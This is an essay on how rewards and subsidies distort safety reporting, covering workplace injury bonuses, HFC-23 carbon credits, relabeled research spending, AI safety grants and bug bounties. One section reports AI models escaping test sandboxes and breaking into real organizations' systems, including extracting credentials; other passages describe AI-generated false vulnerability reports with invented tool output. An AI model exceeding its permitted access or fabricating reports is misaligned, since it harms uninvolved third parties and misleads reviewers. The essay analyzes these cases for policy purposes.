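Rate-based programs are common. GAO estimated from a national survey that 22% of US manufacturers had one in 2010 and 14% had a behavior-based program. Among manufacturers with at least 250 workers, 45% had a rate-based program. Some of the pressure to have one probably comes from customers. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those with a customer who had asked to see their injury rates had a rate-based program, compared with 13% of the rest.

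GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and industry officials, several of whom thought rate-based programs discourage reporting, especially when the reward is large and the injury is easy to hide. But GAO found only two studies from 2001 to 2011 on how incentive programs affect reporting, and neither found a relationship.

Those two studies are weak grounds for reassurance. One covered only behavior-based programs, which give workers no reason to hide injuries. The other covered rate-based programs, but it asked nurses in two states how often people at their workplaces reported injuries, and the nurses may have been wrong. A third study, of the construction industry, is harder to reconcile with the experts' view. It found that behavior-based programs lowered injury rates but rate-based programs had no effect. If workers had been hiding many injuries to earn rate-based bonuses, the recorded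 rate should have fallen.

The evidence is thin partly because researchers seldom have access to the medical records that would reveal unreported injuries.

For *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (2013), Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues collected anonymous surveys from 1,020 apprentice carpenters at union training schools in and around Chicago and St. Louis; 85% of the people they approached took part. More than 30% of the apprentices said that people on their current site rarely or never reported injuries.

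The survey linked underreporting to punishment much more clearly than to rewards. Apprentices were about half as likely to say that people reported injuries all or most of the time where employers disciplined injured workers or threatened to. Apprentices were over 20% more likely to say this where individuals or work groups got rewards for low injury numbers. Rewards for supervisors made no difference.

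Sites that gave prizes also tended to coach workers about unsafe behavior and may have been better run, so reporting at those sites does not show that prizes encourage honesty. Lipscomb and colleagues warn that the lack of a link between the programs and reporting is not evidence that the programs had no effect. Some apprentices had seen prizes discourage reporting. One described the attitude on crews as "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days." Another, however, thought prizes were the only thing that worked. Of the 150 apprentices who knew of coworkers charging a work injury to their private health insurance, 37% gave as a reason fear of discipline or of losing prizes, which the question did not separate.

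Another way to look for hidden injuries is to compare minor injuries with serious ones. Real improvements in safety should reduce both, but people can hide only the minor ones. A 2022 review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, describes a study of farms whose insurance premiums depended on their claims. Injury claims fell, but claims for injuries that kept someone from working for 30 days or more did not, which is consistent with some underreporting. The review also describes a transport company where economic incentives for workers reduced accidents, perhaps partly because vehicle damage is harder to hide than a minor injury.

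Lipscomb and colleagues describe a large university building project in Colorado that showed the opposite pattern. The project rewarded workers and supervisors for having few injuries, but it also penalized people for failing to report injuries and worked to remove hazards. It recorded many minor injuries and few serious ones, as one would expect if people were reporting honestly and the site was fairly safe.

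Rate-based bonuses probably suppress some reports of minor injuries, but nobody has measured how many, and no study has shown that these bonuses typically make workers less safe. There is stronger evidence that punishment discourages reporting. Management's general attitude seems to matter more than either bonuses or punishment. GAO found 21 studies of what it calls safety culture, which includes open discussion of hazards and attention to training, and 16 of them linked a good safety culture to safer behavior, fewer injuries or more reporting. A bonus that has no effect at a plant where workers trust their foreman might do a good deal of harm where they don't.

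Employers can avoid most of the risk of hidden accidents by rewarding something other than a clean record, such as reducing hazards before anyone gets hurt. Researchers at the Harvard School of Public Health and Northeastern University designed a program that does this on building sites, according to *Testing a Better Recognition Tool*.

### Texas City and the Deepwater Horizon

Even if everyone reported injuries honestly, the injuries counted in the most dangerous industries would still have little to do with the accidents that kill many people at once.

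In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. Operators restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and caught fire. According to GAO, the refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker reported in 2007 that workers had feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions. It also concluded that BP had mistaken its improving personal injury rates for a sign that its refining processes were safe.

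Personal safety covers slips, falls and cut hands, which employers prevent with handrails, gloves and tidy floors. Process safety includes preventing explosions, which requires working gauges, sound pipes and relief valves, and operators who know what is inside the equipment. A plant can lower its injury rate by spending more on personal safety while neglecting process safety.

Explosions are also too rare for a yearly count to be a useful measure of safety. Suppose a refinery has a 2% chance of a major explosion each year, which gives it an 82% chance of getting through a decade without one. If cuts to maintenance double the yearly risk, that chance falls only to 66%. Ten years without an explosion are therefore weak evidence that the plant is safe, and one year, the usual period for a bonus, is hardly any evidence. Minor injuries are frequent enough that their number changes from year to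 year, which makes them attractive to anyone designing a bonus.

Many of these schemes assume that careless workers cause most accidents. Lipscomb and colleagues trace the assumption to H. W. Heinrich, who reported in the early 1930s that unsafe acts by workers caused 88% of workplace accidents. Heinrich had relied on accident reports by supervisors, who were quick to blame the workers. Paying workers to be more careful does little about hazards such as a corroded pipe.

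On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people, nine of whom worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. Managers from Transocean and BP were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. The next spring, Transocean told its shareholders that by its statistical measures 2010 had been its "best year in safety performance". It paid its executives two-thirds of their target safety bonus for that year. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

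Transocean's claim about its best year for safety was probably arithmetically correct. One of its two measures was the rate of recordable incidents, which counts a death as one case, the same as a cut that needs stitches. A company with thousands of workers can have 11 deaths in one night and still improve its rate if enough other workers avoid minor injuries over the year.

Neither case shows that a bonus caused a disaster. Transocean paid its 2010 bonus after the explosion, and investigators traced both accidents to many technical and managerial failures. The bonuses rewarded people for a number that barely reflected the main danger. This could have drawn attention away from that danger, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, but nobody knows how BP's or Transocean's managers would have spent their time without the bonuses.

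### Exemption from inspection

Employers get rewards for clean records too. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs the Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt sites with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections. To stay in the programs, a site must have kept its average injury and illness rate below its industry's average in at least one of the latest three years, according to the US Government Accountability Office. OSHA reevaluates members every three to five years and may still inspect them after a death, a serious injury or a complaint.

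Rewarding low reported injury counts with fewer inspections, unlike paying a cash bonus, makes hidden injuries harder to discover. Inspectors can find them by interviewing workers and comparing the employer's log with medical records, but they visit a site less often if it hides enough injuries to qualify as exemplary.

The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, reported in 2011 that at least 80 workers had died at member sites since 2000, and that inspectors had found serious violations in at least 47 of those cases. In a 2009 audit, the GAO had criticized OSHA for letting sites stay in the program after deaths without documenting whether they still qualified. These findings show poor oversight, but they don't show that membership made the sites more dangerous. The program had over 2,000 sites by then, many of them large plants in hazardous industries, and the Center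 didn't compare the death count with deaths at similar plants outside the program.

OSHA saw the danger of combining the two rewards, and in June 2011 it barred members from running their own rate-based programs. Officials in one region estimated that almost 20% of their member sites were breaking the new policy.

OSHA's position on other employers has moved back and forth. David Michaels, then its head, said the agency strongly disapproved of "parties and prizes for not reporting injuries", according to Safety+Health's *What's your reward?*. In a March 2012 memo, OSHA called programs that discourage reporting "problematic" and warned that taking a reward away from someone for reporting an injury could be unlawful discrimination, according to Safety+Health's *Safety incentive programs*. A rule that took effect at the end of 2016 went further and prohibited employers from discouraging reports.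 SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, quotes OSHA's reasoning that incentive programs can keep injuries out of the official records.

In October 2018, under a new administration, OSHA wrote in another memo that the rule did not ban rate-based programs. An employer may withhold a bonus because of a reported injury as long as it takes adequate precautions to avoid discouraging reports. For example, it could also reward workers for identifying hazards, or train them in their right to report. The wording of the 2016 rule did not change, and OSHA had not withdrawn the 2018 memo by 2025. A later administration could reverse the policy with another memo.

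The 2018 position is defensible given the evidence, because a complete ban would have rested largely on expert opinion and would have covered projects like the one in Colorado. But an employer can satisfy the memo with a training session and a poster while the foreman keeps telling workers to stay quiet about accidents.

### When AI companies disclose incidents

The most important AI accident reports so far have come from developers. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, a competitor, had the same sort of problem and didn't know it. Two days after the disclosure, it began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests, as it explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*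 (2026).

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had reached the open internet and broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organizations, and the earliest was in April. The models were told to break into a fictional target and were wrongly told that they had no internet access. In one case, a model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

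The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, Bloomberg reported on December 4. They could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission has only asked for information and is assessing the replies. Under the AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers accidents during testing.

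There is a good case for investigating. The models broke into the systems of outsiders who had not agreed to take part in any test. Voluntary disclosure was also incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported that three days after OpenAI's announcement, executives at other AI companies were demanding details of how the break-in happened, and OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. By the end of July, OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organizations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). Both companies later voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, which judged them insufficient, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). If disclosing an accident guaranteed that it would not be investigated, a careless developer could escape the consequences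 of each accident by announcing it.

Other developers may learn to conceal incidents. Anthropic's victims had not noticed the intrusions, so the company could probably have kept them secret for some time. A company in that position that thinks only of fines will disclose an incident only if the fine for doing so is lower than the fine for concealment multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the Commission fined companies 1% of sales for a disclosed incident and the maximum 3% for a concealed one, concealment would be cheaper whenever the chance of getting caught was below one in three. If that chance were 10%, the fine for a disclosed incident would have to be below 0.3% of sales to make disclosure cheaper. The cap on fines therefore limits how heavily the Commission can fine companies that come forward without giving others a reason to hide incidents.

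Real companies consider more than fines. Employees leak, victims sue, and a concealed break-in would damage a developer's reputation more than an admitted one. Both companies also made their disclosures within two weeks of August 2, when the Commission's power to fine them began, so the prospect of enforcement did not stop them from disclosing. But they may not have expected an investigation, and the next company will expect one.

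Companies can also avoid looking for incidents, which may be a greater danger than concealing them. About one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed was bad, and it found them only because it went looking. A developer that never rereads its old test records can claim a clean record without lying. An internal bonus for a year without incidents would also discourage staff from checking, since the easiest way to earn it is to read fewer records. Regulators would find this avoidance harder to prove than a falsified injury log.

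The carpenters' experience suggests that penalties are a bigger concern here than lost rewards, although a company with lawyers is not much like an apprentice afraid of losing a job. Aviation has addressed the same problem with a confidential reporting system. Within its existing powers, the Commission could reduce the risk by investigating how the models got out but imposing much smaller fines for incidents that were promptly disclosed. It could also ask developers that have reported nothing whether they have looked. Otherwise, the two companies that searched their records and published what they found will face investigation, while a company that did neither will keep a clean record.

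## Subsidies claimed by creating hazards or renaming ordinary work

A bonus for a clean record gives a company a reason to make its hazards look small, but a subsidy for removing hazards gives it a reason to create them so that it can be paid to remove them. It can also claim the subsidy by renaming work it was already doing, and neither practice improves safety. The best evidence that companies create hazards for money comes from the chemical industry, and Chinese tax records give some idea of how common renaming is.

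### What a tonne of waste gas was worth

HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas produced as waste when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant also used to make Teflon. Factories in developing countries used to release HFC-23 into the air. From 2006, a United Nations scheme called the Clean Development Mechanism gave them credits for burning it instead. They could sell the credits to governments and companies in rich countries, and each credit allowed the buyer to emit one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The scheme treated a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory earned 11,700 credits for every tonne it burned.

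Credits sold for about €12 in the early years, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), a campaign group. Burning a tonne of HFC-23 therefore brought in about €140,400. Factories that already had an incinerator spent €0.06 to €0.07 per credit, or about €800 a tonne, to burn it, according to Öko-Institut's *Options for continuing GHG abatement from CDM and JI industrial gas projects* (2014).

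Extra waste was also cheap to make. The refrigerant and the waste gas, HFC-23, both come from chloroform, so a factory that runs its process less carefully gets more waste and less refrigerant. It loses a little over a tonne of refrigerant for each extra tonne of HFC-23. The refrigerant sold in China for 15,000 yuan a tonne, roughly €1,500, before its price fell in 2008, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010). The loss was therefore about €2,000 per extra tonne of HFC-23. A factory could also make more of both chemicals. At a typical waste rate of 3%, it would have to make 33 tonnes of refrigerant to get one tonne of HFC-23. That would cost about €50,000 if production cost as much as the selling price, which is probably an overestimate.

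| Per extra tonne of HFC-23 | Running the process badly | Making more refrigerant and throwing it away |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of credits | €140,400 | €140,400 |
| Cost of burning the gas | €800 | €800 |
| Cost of making the gas | €2,000 | €50,000 |
| Profit | €137,600 | €89,600 |
| Profit after China's 65% tax on credit sales | €46,300 | −€1,700 |

These figures are rough and leave out the cost of building the incinerator, but a factory outside China could have thrown away all of its refrigerant and still made a large profit. The Chinese tax made that unprofitable at a credit price of €12, but factories in China could still profit greatly from running the process badly.

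Gujarat Fluorochemicals, India's largest producer of the refrigerant, earned about $187 million from credits and $15.5 million from selling refrigerant in the 2012 financial year, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. It used its credit profits to build a chemical complex that included another refrigerant plant.

### Factories with and without credits

The scheme's designers saw the danger and limited what a factory could earn. Only factories that had run for at least three years between 2000 and 2004 could take part, and they got no credits for production above their past maximum. Credits covered waste only up to the lowest rate the factory had recorded in those years or 3%, whichever was lower.

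Factories had a chance to inflate these limits. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) points out that the HFC-23 program became public in 2003 but used production records through 2004. A factory that raised its output in 2004 could earn more credits in every later year.

The limits also gave factories no reason to produce less waste than they could claim for. Carbon Market Watch reviewed the monitoring reports of the 17 factories that had received credits by February 2010. Eleven ran at or just above their waste limit, although waste rates at most factories had varied much more before the scheme. One ran below its limit in its first reporting period and above it in every later one, perhaps because its managers did not understand the rules at first. Three were sometimes above their limit and sometimes below it, as one would expect if their managers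 ignored the credits or did not want to exploit them.

The clearest evidence comes from the other two factories. Each had a reporting period in which it had already used up its credits for the year, so its waste rate didn't affect its income. Both had much lower waste rates in that period, one as low as 1.1%. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, also reported that factories made significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. The scheme's rules also seemed to determine how much refrigerant factories made. One factory made 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached its limit, then cut back or shut down until the next crediting year began on May 1.

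The factories may have scheduled necessary maintenance for periods when they had no credits to lose, which would explain the shutdowns but not the lower waste rates. Two factories are a small sample, but each was compared with itself, so differences in equipment between factories can't explain the result.

In November 2011 the UN cut the maximum waste rate that could earn credits to 1%. This was a good fix because even the most careful factory would probably produce that much waste, so producing more would earn it no extra credits. Carbon Market Watch had asked for 0.2%. According to the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001*, the UN also considered a higher rate, such as 1.2%, for factories that also burned the gas from production lines outside the scheme. By then the European Union, the largest buyer, had already voted to ban HFC-23 credits from its carbon market from April 2013.

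### Russian factories without limits

Russian factories earned credits under Joint Implementation, a related scheme for industrialized countries. Three of the four Russian projects that burned HFC-23 or sulfur hexafluoride (SF6), another powerful greenhouse gas, removed the safeguards from their project documents in 2011, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. The fourth project had never included any safeguards.

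Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss published a study of these factories in 2015. At one of them, waste SF6 rose from 2% of useful SF6 production before the factory could earn credits to 16.9% afterward, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Production of useful chemicals did not rise to match. HFC-23 waste rates were around 1% before the projects began and rose above 4% at one factory, the Environmental Investigation Agency reports. Schneider estimated that 28 to 33 million of the 54 million credits the factories received, more than half, were excess.

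The factories burned the extra gas, so it did no direct harm, but selling the credits did, as Yeo (2015) explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*. A country that bought a credit could emit an extra tonne of carbon dioxide on the assumption that Russia had cut its emissions by a tonne, but a Russian factory had only made extra waste gas and burned it.

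To guard against worthless credits, Joint Implementation required a country to give up one tonne of its own emission allowance for every credit it issued. If a project had not cut emissions, the country would then have to cut them somewhere else. But Russia's industry had collapsed after the fall of the Soviet Union, and its allowance was so far above its emissions that it could give up allowances without cutting anything. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, estimate that about three-quarters of all the scheme's credits, most of them for other kinds of project, probably did not represent additional cuts. They think the scheme may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes.

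### Did the credits do net harm?

The Russian credits very probably backfired. It is less clear whether credits backfired in developing countries, where factories burned much gas that they would otherwise have released. Their limits were fixed while the industry was growing, so some factories probably burned gas without earning credits. Munnings and colleagues compared these uncredited cuts with the undeserved credits at 12 factories in China and Mexico from 2006 to 2013. The result depends mostly on what the factories would have done without the scheme. The table shows their estimates, converted to millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a plus sign for higher emissions.

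| Without credits, HFC-23 emissions would have... | Net effect if factories inflated their limits | Net effect if two factories also ran only for the credits |
|---|---|---|
| fallen, as factories installed incinerators anyway | +118 | +147 |
| grown slowly until 2007, then stayed level | about 0 | +40 |
| kept growing | −503 | −430 |

Munnings and colleagues think the most likely result is the one in the middle row of the first results column, which would mean that the scheme had almost no net effect on emissions. The growth rate in that row came from a single expert, so the result is less precise than it looks. The calculation also assumes that factories burned all their waste, including the part that earned no credits.

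These figures don't reflect later estimates that a tonne of HFC-23 causes as much warming as 12,690 to 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, rather than the 11,700 the UN used. Burning a tonne therefore prevented more warming than the credits allowed buyers to cause. Correcting for this changes the most likely result from about zero to a cut of roughly 40 to 130 million tonnes.

The credits in developing countries were therefore probably more wasteful than harmful. In 2007 the law professor Michael Wara estimated that they would be worth €4.7 billion by 2012, while destroying the gas would cost about €100 million.

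Munnings and colleagues knew of no factory in a developing country that had installed an incinerator outside the scheme, which may make the top row seem too pessimistic. But governments could have required incinerators, and the credits gave them a reason not to, because a factory could not easily claim credits for something the law already required. China's government had collected almost $2 billion from its tax on credits by the end of 2012, mostly from HFC-23 credits.

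### After the payments stopped

Global emissions of HFC-23 fell from 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009, according to Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*. As production grew, they rose again to 14,500 tonnes in 2014. By the end of that year, factories had stopped burning the gas for credits. The price of a credit had fallen below €1 after the European ban and similar ones elsewhere, and many companies had threatened to release their gas. Stanley and colleagues think some factories switched off their incinerators and others kept them running, while new factories released at least part of their waste. Indian factories could legally release the gas until October 2016, although many already had the equipment to burn it for about €800 a tonne.

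Emissions reached a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018. By then China and India had reported burning nearly all of their waste gas, which should have cut global emissions to 2,400 tonnes in 2017. Stanley and colleagues conclude that the reported cuts had not fully happened, that someone was secretly making large amounts of refrigerant, or both. Emissions rose to a new record of 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and fell to 13,900 by 2022, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency.

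The 2018 record came four years after the credits ended, when other programs had replaced them, so the credits alone are not to blame. They also had an advantage over those programs, because factories had to have outside auditors check their figures before they got paid. While the credits lasted, reported cuts agreed fairly well with measurements of the atmosphere, but the cuts reported later did not. A government that stops an overpriced safety subsidy should have a legal requirement ready to replace it, or people may stop doing even very cheap safety work. In 2014, Öko-Institut recommended regulation for this reason, or funding based on the actual cost of burning the gas.

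### Renamed research in China

Renaming ordinary work is easier than creating a hazard because it requires only new paperwork. China gives a tax cut to firms that spend more than a certain share of their sales on research and development. A firm that needs to spend 5 million yuan to qualify but spends only 4 million could hire more researchers, or its accountants could relabel 1 million yuan of office costs as research. The firm has a strong incentive to relabel because the whole tax cut depends on that last million.

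In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) use tax records to estimate that 24.2% of the research spending firms reported was for something else. An earlier summary of the work (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) mentions administrative expenses as one source of the relabeled spending.

The tax cut also led to real research. Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, one of the economists, told a student newspaper that it had raised productivity and growth, but that the renaming made it "more costly than you otherwise would think" (Tong, 2018, *Chinese companies leverage 'research and development' for tax cuts, study finds*). Chen and colleagues conclude that the program is still worthwhile if other firms benefit even modestly from the research. The renaming therefore wasted public money but did not make the program backfire.

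The 24.2% also understates how much of the subsidized spending would have happened anyway. A firm already well above the threshold gets the tax cut for real research it would have done anyway. Economists say that such research lacks additionality. An auditor can catch renaming by checking what the money bought, but invoices and laboratory visits don't show what the firm would have done without the subsidy.

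Renaming ordinary work as safety work can lower safety if someone relies on the new label. A worthless carbon credit did harm because its buyer emitted more. Similarly, a regulator who believes a company has doubled its safety research may inspect the company less, and a government that counts renamed work as safety research may decide that the field has enough money.

### Paying for AI safety research

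Governments, companies and foundations all subsidize AI safety research. The UK's Alignment Project is worth £27 million. In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The same year, the US National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million for research on safe AI, in partnership with the foundation Open Philanthropy. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers called for much more in *Science* in 2024, writing that companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

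These grants give developers little reason to create hazards. A frontier developer would not make a model more dangerous to win a £1 million grant, and the grant would not grow with the danger. The refrigerant factories, by contrast, controlled how much waste they produced and earned far more per tonne than they spent making and burning it. A program that paid developers for each dangerous behavior they removed from a model could recreate those conditions, much as a bug bounty can attract reports of flaws that don't exist.

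Renaming is a greater risk, especially with a rule like the one-third target. Suppose a company spends $90 million of its $900 million research budget on preventing catastrophic failures, and another $150 million on making its products reliable, filtering offensive content and protecting customers' data. If it calls all of this safety, it reports $240 million and needs only $60 million more to reach a third. Much of that relabeling would be defensible, since unreliable products can hurt people. An auditor can tell that an office salary is not research, but has no clear rule for deciding whether reliability work counts as safety.

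Grants for specific projects are harder to abuse in this way, because reviewers can read the proposal and decide whether the work is about safety. But they can't tell whether the grant leads to safety work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The researcher might have found the money elsewhere, or joined a company and done similar work there. A university that wins a grant may move its own money to another subject. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project might have come out of money it would otherwise have spent on its own safety staff. Researchers could compare HFC-23 factories in periods with and without credits, but they can't observe the same research team with and without its grant.

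A funder can partly test whether its grants fund work that would have happened anyway by comparing applicants who barely won a grant with applicants who barely missed one. Choosing by lottery among proposals of about equal quality would make the comparison more reliable. If most of the rejected applicants do the same work anyway, the grants add little. Either comparison would need many applicants, and the Alignment Project made only 60 grants in its first round. Funders would also still have to judge whether the research made AI any safer.

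### Safety research that also improves the product

A grant for work that would have happened anyway wastes money. Some critics have a more serious worry, that safety research can make AI more capable or easier to sell and so bring dangerous systems sooner.

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers more like the ones people preferred. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017, partly to make AI systems do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger that lacked this training. ChatGPT, which used the same method, came out later that year and set off a rush of investment. The critics say safety researchers had turned an awkward text generator into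 a product.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Christiano argued that companies would soon have found some other way to make their models useful, so the research did not speed up the arrival of powerful AI by much. He also argued that it gave researchers a simple method to study and improve before they tried to control more capable systems. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika took a stricter view in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They want researchers to improve safety relative to general capabilities, and to avoid work that mainly raises both together. It is difficult to check whether work meets this standard, partly because more capable models also score higher on many safety benchmarks.

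The dispute is partly about additionality. The net effect of a grant is roughly

p × S − q × H

where S is the safety benefit of the research and H is the harm from making AI more capable. The share of the benefit that would have been absent without the grant is p, and q is the same share for the harm. If companies would have done all of the work anyway, p and q are both zero, and the grant changes nothing. A critic therefore can't say both that companies would have paid for the research on the same schedule and that the subsidy sped up AI. Christiano's defense amounts to saying that q was small, because companies wanted the commercial part regardless, while p was larger. If S is 10, H is 20, p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, the grant does good (6 − 2 = 4), even though the research looks harmful when p and q are left out. If q is 0.5, it backfires (6 − 10 = −4).

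Nobody has measured these quantities for human feedback or any other method. The early work came from companies with strong commercial reasons to pursue it, which suggests that q was well below 1. But a method that arrives a year early can still do harm if society needed that year to prepare.

Subsidies are safer when they fund work that companies can't sell. A test that detects whether a model is hiding dangerous abilities may delay a product launch, so developers have less reason to pay for it. A subsidy for such a test is therefore more likely to fund work that wouldn't otherwise happen, and less likely to speed up AI development. But companies may not use the test. Some people argue that this kind of research could even increase danger, because cautious companies would adopt the findings and slow down, while reckless ones would ignore them and pull ahead. Research that improves the product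 doesn't have this problem, since every company will want it. Funders who choose research that wouldn't happen without them may therefore get findings that developers use only when a law or a customer requires it.

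## Bug bounties: false reports, bought silence and narrow scope

A bug bounty pays outsiders only for the flaws they find, whereas a research grant pays people before anyone knows what they will find. The company doesn't have to guess which researchers deserve money, but someone has to read every report. Since 2024, AI tools have made reports so easy to write that some programs can't keep up. Companies can also misuse bounties by paying for silence or excluding the most serious dangers.

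### From report to payment

A company first publishes the scope of its bounty, which lists the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the four stages that follow. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it, reviewers check the report, the company fixes the flaw, and the researcher gets paid. In the second stage, called triage, reviewers reject a report without payment if it is wrong, outside the scope or too minor to matter. Many companies use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to take in reports and handle payments.

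Checking a security report is slow even when the report is worthless. The free program curl, which moves data over the internet, has perhaps 30 billion installations in devices such as phones, cars and televisions. Seven experienced developers check its security reports. Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that several of them usually assess each report, which takes from hours to several days. They ask the sender questions and test any code that came with the report. According to the website coclaw, Stenberg said each report takes three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total.

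Sending a report used to take work too. Someone will send one if

p × R > c

where p is the chance that the reviewers accept it, R is the reward and c is what the report costs to produce. Suppose a researcher values an hour at $50 and needs ten hours to find and document a flaw. At $2,500, which is roughly what curl paid for a flaw of medium severity, the work pays off only if the chance of acceptance is above 20%. If a chatbot can write the report for a dollar, it pays off whenever the chance is above one in 2,500. The reviewers' hours don't appear in the formula, because the sender doesn't pay for them.

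### The end of curl's bounty

The curl project ran a bug bounty from April 2019 to January 31, 2026. An outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards for many years. According to Stenberg, researchers reported 87 confirmed flaws and earned over $100,000, or about $1,150 per flaw. That is a very good price for finding flaws in such widely used software, and Stenberg credits the bounty with making curl better.

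For years, more than 15% of the reports to curl's bug bounty described real flaws. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* gives an earlier count of 73 confirmed reports out of 477, with about six reports arriving each month. In 2025 the confirmed share fell below 5%. At 15%, the team had to check between five and six false reports for every real one, and at 5%, 19. If false reports take as long as the average report, the time wasted for each real flaw rose from 8–66 hours to 28–228 hours. Many false reports are quicker to dismiss, but some are convincing. In May 2025 someone reported a flaw in a function that curl doesn't contain and supported the claim with invented output from a debugging tool.

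Stenberg tried several defenses before giving up on the bounty, as Brockmeier (2026) recounts in *Open source security in spite of AI*. A form included a question about whether senders had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned senders could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg suspected that money was the main attraction, since curl paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, and senders called nearly everything critical.

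| Period | Reward | Reports | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early years | Yes | About 6 a month | Over 15% confirmed |
| 2025 | Yes | 3 or 4 a week by September | Under 5% confirmed |
| February 2026 | No | Fewer than before | Some false reports |
| Late May 2026 | No | More than one a day | Much higher than before |
| Late October 2026 | No | About 10 a day for several days | False reports rare |

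The number of reports fell at first, but curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub on the same day it ended the reward. In a February 12, 2026 update, Stenberg couldn't tell whether the decline would last or whether the move had caused it. False reports had already appeared on GitHub. The project returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without paying for reports. Stenberg said that by April, reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate and were of good quality.

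The flood of reports that followed was different. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that almost all the made-up reports had stopped by spring 2026, even though all of the hundreds of reports in the preceding months had involved AI. Stenberg (2026) announced that curl had fixed 22 security flaws in a single October release, including its first high-severity flaw since 2023. Nobody had earned a bounty for finding these flaws.

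### Was the money to blame?

The number of reports and the share of false ones need separate explanations. Bounties can't explain the number in 2026, which was far higher than before even though curl paid nothing. Better AI tools are the obvious cause, and publicity may have contributed. Stenberg announced in May that Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic, had found one flaw in curl, and AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security tools, believes this set off a wave of research. People can also still gain recognition for finding flaws after a bounty ends. AISLE has a commercial reason to seek it, since each flaw it finds advertises its product. According to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), the company's engineers found 35 flaws in curl over about a year, more than any other group or person ever has.

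Whether money caused the false reports is less clear. They became rare after the payments stopped, but AI tools became much more accurate at about the same time. Reports did not rise meaningfully at Ruby, Node and Rails, three software projects that also paid bounties, over the year before curl ended its program, so bounties don't always attract a flood of reports. An audience member at Stenberg's February talk came from a project where reports had increased by 600% even though it had never paid a bounty.

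On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty for open-source software, which began in 2022 and covers projects such as the programming language Go. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google still accepts some reports of product flaws through its cloud bounty, and it invites researchers to submit security improvements to a program that pays for them. The pause has no end date, but Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

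In the same month, a program that paid was overwhelmed by invalid reports, while one that didn't pay was getting mostly accurate ones. People had the same AI tools for both, so the money probably still attracts some bad reports. But the two programs may define a bad report differently. About 43% of curl's reports in 2026 described a real fault that wasn't a security problem, and Google may count such reports as invalid.

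Accurate reports can be as much of a burden as false ones. In November, a free scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 reports of security flaws at once. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the developers confirmed five of them, while 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the facts backward, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described. Better reports also take longer to check, because reviewers can't dismiss them at a glance.

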